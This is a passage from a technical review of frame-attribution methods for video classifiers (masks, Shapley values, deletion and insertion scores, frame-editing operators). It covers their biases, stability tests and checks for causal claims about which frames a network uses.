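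A mask does not reveal harmful frames, meaning those that lower the classifier's score. Deletion does not remove them, because that would raise the score, and preservation drops them along with the irrelevant frames. Shapley values distinguish the two kinds, since they are negative for harmful frames and near zero for irrelevant ones.

The methods gave more similar results on TSN, which averages over frames, than on TRN. Shapley values correlated with the other two methods at 0.85 and 0.89 on TSN, but only 0.60 and 0.56 on TRN. This is plausible, since the choice of method should matter more when a frame's effect depends on which other frames are present.

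Price and Damen also subtracted a frame's value for the predicted class from its value for the correct one. In one misclassified clip of a rolling battery, the early frames had higher values for the predicted class, "pulling from left to right", and the frames in which the battery rolled had higher values for the correct class. A mask for a single class score cannot provide this comparison, but a mask could be optimised for the difference between two scores.

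Shapley values become hard to interpret when many frames look alike. If eight frames show the event and any one of them is enough, each gets only 0.1, so the frames of a long, obvious event can seem less important than those of a short one. *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) merges neighbouring frames before dividing the credit. It uses one frame to stand in for a growing run of neighbours and starts a new group when the network's preference for its first answer weakens too much. At one setting, this reduced 16 frames to an average of 4.5 groups on UCF101 and 6.4 on Something-Something, and the network's first answer stayed the same in 98.3 and 90.5 per cent of clips respectively. With five groups, exact Shapley values take 32 runs of the network.

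### Content and order

A network may depend on frame 9 because of what the frame shows or because it comes after frame 3. For example, frame 3 might show an open cupboard and frame 9 the same cupboard closed. Editing frames 3 through 9 gives different results depending on the operator.

| Edit | Pictures in the run | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | All replaced by the frame before the run | Stops, then jumps at the end |
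| Reverse | All kept | Goes backwards, with jumps at both ends |
| Shuffle | All kept | Becomes a series of random jumps |

If freezing the frames lowers the score but reversing and shuffling them do not, the score depends on the frames' content but not on their order. If all three lower the score, order may matter, or the jumps between frames may have disturbed the network. If only reversing lowers it, the reversed frames probably resemble another class. For example, a clip of someone closing a cupboard looks like someone opening it when reversed, and this added evidence for "opening" can lower the score for "closing" even if the score didn't depend on the original movement.

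Sevilla-Lara and colleagues used shuffling to find classes that people cannot recognise when the frames are out of order. They tested people because a drop in a network's accuracy would also depend on how well that network handles time. Different annotators watched 15 to 30 videos per class, either intact or as a shuffled slide show without apparent motion. For each video, they chose one of 5 to 15 similar actions, so someone watching a barbecue had to tell it from other kinds of food preparation.

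The researchers looked for classes in which people were right more than 70 per cent of the time on intact videos and much less often on shuffled ones. Accuracy had to drop by more than 40 percentage points for Kinetics, a large collection of human action videos, and by more than 60 points for Something-Something. They also added actions that annotators often chose by mistake, such as closing instead of opening. This gave 32 of the 400 classes in Kinetics and 18 of the 174 in Something-Something. Both shares are small, though they are not directly comparable because the thresholds differ.

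The drop was 73 points for ski jumping, which people confused with other kinds of skiing, and 67 points for playing cards, which they confused with shuffling cards. For sneezing it was 47 points. The clothes, objects and background look much the same across such similar actions, so a single frame does little to distinguish them.

These results describe how people recognise the classes, and a network might do so differently. It might recognise ski jumping from a detail of the slope that people ignore, or rely on frame order for an action that people can identify from one frame. The study does suggest testing frame masks on clips that people need to see in order. If a network classifies such clips correctly and shuffling the selected frames has no effect, the experimenter should look for a cue that people missed.

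### Removing frames from video detectors

Video object detectors offer a simple test of whether a network uses more than one frame, because they must locate objects in a particular target frame. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* compares two kinds of detector. Stacked detectors treat several frames as extra colour channels of one image and apply 2D filters, while the others use 3D filters. Removing the target frame made the stacked detectors collapse, but the 3D detectors could still make predictions from earlier frames. Lowering the picture quality in the middle of the sequence hurt the 3D detectors more than the stacked ones.

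The target frame was necessary for the stacked detectors, and the earlier frames were at least partly sufficient for the 3D detectors. The paper calls this recovery a sign of real temporal reliance. The recovery shows that the 3D detectors use other frames, but they may use them as separate images and ignore their order. If an object has hardly moved, a detector can locate it from an earlier frame without using order. Shuffling the earlier frames would help to check whether the 3D detectors use order.

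The additional frames also helped more on some tasks than on others. They gave little benefit in scenes from kidney transplant operations, where appearance was usually enough. They helped much more in locating the joints of dairy cows, especially when something hid part of the animal. Testing the detectors on only one of these tasks would have given a misleading picture of what they can do.

### Clips unlike the training data

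A clip with repeated frames is unusual, and a network may respond to the repetition itself. Price and Damen therefore reject frame copying and train a separate small network for each sequence length, so that a missing frame just makes the sequence shorter. Wijayasingha objects that the resulting values explain this new model and not the original. Both objections are sound. Copying seems the better choice for auditing a network already in use, because the results at least concern that network, but the experimenter then has to find out how much the copying itself contributes.

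That contribution can be positive. When Wijayasingha reduced UCF101 clips to about 4.5 repeated frames, the gap between the network's highest raw score and the average of the next three grew by about 12 per cent on average. Part of the rise comes from the procedure, which chooses each stand-in frame by its effect on this gap. Still, if a freeze leaves the score unchanged, simplifying the clip may have raised the score as much as losing evidence lowered it.

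Interpolating the missing frames, like inpainting a region of an image, can restore what the experimenter removed. If a ball is visible before and after a gap, an interpolation program can draw it at roughly the right place in between. Wijayasingha avoids interpolation for this reason.

### Random weights, seeds and starting masks

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes. To test this, Fong and colleagues replaced the weights of VGG16 with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and learned new extremal perturbations along the way. The masks changed markedly, so it is unlikely that they just trace objects or edges in the picture. Fong and colleagues showed this with example images but did not report how much the masks changed across a dataset.

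A mask that changes when the network's weights are randomised can still be wrong, because a search that exploits artefacts would also find different masks for networks with different weaknesses. The test is more informative when the mask barely changes, particularly for temporal masks. If a search starts with a run of frames in the middle of the clip and finds nearly the same run for a trained network and a random one, the starting mask and the penalties probably determined the result.

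Repeating the search on the same network tests whether the result is stable. Vasu and colleagues ran their method with three random seeds per setting, and the standard deviations of the scores were at most 0.035 on EGTEA and 0.062 on Something-Something. The scores are therefore fairly stable, but the masks may still differ. In the example where either frame is enough for the classifier, one search could keep frame 3 and another frame 9, and both would get exactly the same score. Vasu and colleagues also start every search from the same mask values, so their test doesn't measure the effect of the starting point.

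A better test would start from several different masks and compare the frames that the resulting masks select. Overlap can be measured as the number of frames two masks share, divided by the number that at least one of them selects. The overlap expected by chance rises with mask length. In an eight-frame clip, it averages 0.18 for two random masks of two frames each and 0.47 for two random masks of five frames each. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore fairly good evidence of stability for short masks but almost none for long ones.

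If masks overlap little but each preserves the score when tested separately, the network has several sufficient sets of frames. The search has not necessarily failed, and the experimenter should report all the sets found.

### Mask size and the insertion score

Vasu and colleagues used artificial masks to test their claim that insertion scores are biased towards large masks. They filled a fixed share of each mask, which they call its precision, with the top positions in a gradient saliency ranking and chose the rest at random. They then enlarged the masks from 5 to 60 per cent of all positions in the clip.

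| Precision | Insertion, 5% mask | Insertion, 60% mask | Change | Deletion, 5% mask | Deletion, 60% mask | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.282 | 0.328 | +16.4% | 0.268 | 0.236 | −11.8% |
| 50% | 0.303 | 0.444 | +46.6% | 0.252 | 0.224 | −11.1% |
| 90% | 0.314 | 0.505 | +60.8% | 0.242 | 0.218 | −9.9% |

At 90 per cent precision, a mask twelve times as large raised the insertion score by 60.8 per cent but changed the deletion score by only 9.9 per cent. Larger masks did somewhat better on both measures.

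Size alone does not explain the higher insertion scores, because masks chosen mostly at random gain far less than precise ones. A mask with only on and off values does not rank the positions it leaves out. A 5 per cent mask therefore leaves 95 per cent of the clip unranked, while a precise 60 per cent mask places many useful positions ahead of the rest. This extra information raises the insertion score, but a method designed to find a small sufficient set is not meant to provide it.

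Vasu and colleagues also offer a proof of the bias, which assumes that the additional positions raise the score when the larger mask reveals them but have no effect when the test of the smaller mask reveals them later. These assumptions are difficult to satisfy together, and Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that they are idealised. The experiment is better evidence, and it supports comparing insertion scores only between masks of equal size, or comparing complete rankings of all the frames.

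### Checks for a causal claim

Someone who claims that a network's answer depends on certain frames can support the claim with four checks.

1. Apply the final on-off mask and record the class score with the selected frames removed, then with only those frames kept. The search may have worked with blended frames, so its last recorded score is not enough. The handclapping mask for the convolutional LSTM fails this check if its reported score comes from the on-off version.

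2. Repeat the edit with an operator that the search did not use. If the search filled gaps with earlier frames, copy later ones or blank the frames instead. A drop that occurs with only one fill may be due to that fill. Reversal and shuffling test a different claim, about the order of the frames, so their results belong in a separate comparison.

3. Compare the mask with others of the same length and the same number of runs. In a 16-frame clip where frame 1 cannot be frozen, there are only ten ways to freeze six consecutive frames, so one can try them all. The comparison is most useful with the new operator, since the search chose its frames for their effect under the old one.

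4. Build a clip for which the hypothesis predicts a particular result, and write down the prediction before running the network. For the "wash" audit, that clip would consist of copies of one frame.

The third check should include simple rules as well as random choices. On Something-Something, Wijayasingha removed groups of frames in different orders and measured the area under the curve of the class probability, where a lower area means a faster drop. Removing groups in Grad-CAM's order, highest-ranked first, gave an area of 0.477, slightly worse than a random order at 0.460. Occlusion gave 0.439, but removing groups from the end of the clip to the beginning, a rule that ignores both the clip's content and the network, gave 0.402. Only the Shapley rankings did better than that rule, at 0.340 for groups and 0.380 for single frames. Comparing occlusion only with random orders would have suggested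 that it finds important frames, without showing that a fixed order does better.

One of Price and Damen's examples could serve for the fourth check. In a clip of someone closing a cupboard, the Shapley values are highest for the first frame, where the cupboard is open, and for the frame where the door has just closed. This suggests that TRN compares the two states. To test this, one could make a clip whose first half repeats the open frame and whose second half repeats the closed one, then make another with the halves swapped. If the hypothesis is right, the score for "closing" should be high for the first clip and low for the second, and the score for "opening" should do the opposite. High scores for "closing" on both clips would mean that the two frames are enough in either order. Low scores on both would be harder to interpret, because the network might rely on the movement of the door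 or might respond badly to any clip made of two still images. A similar clip for an action that a single frame identifies would help to separate these explanations.
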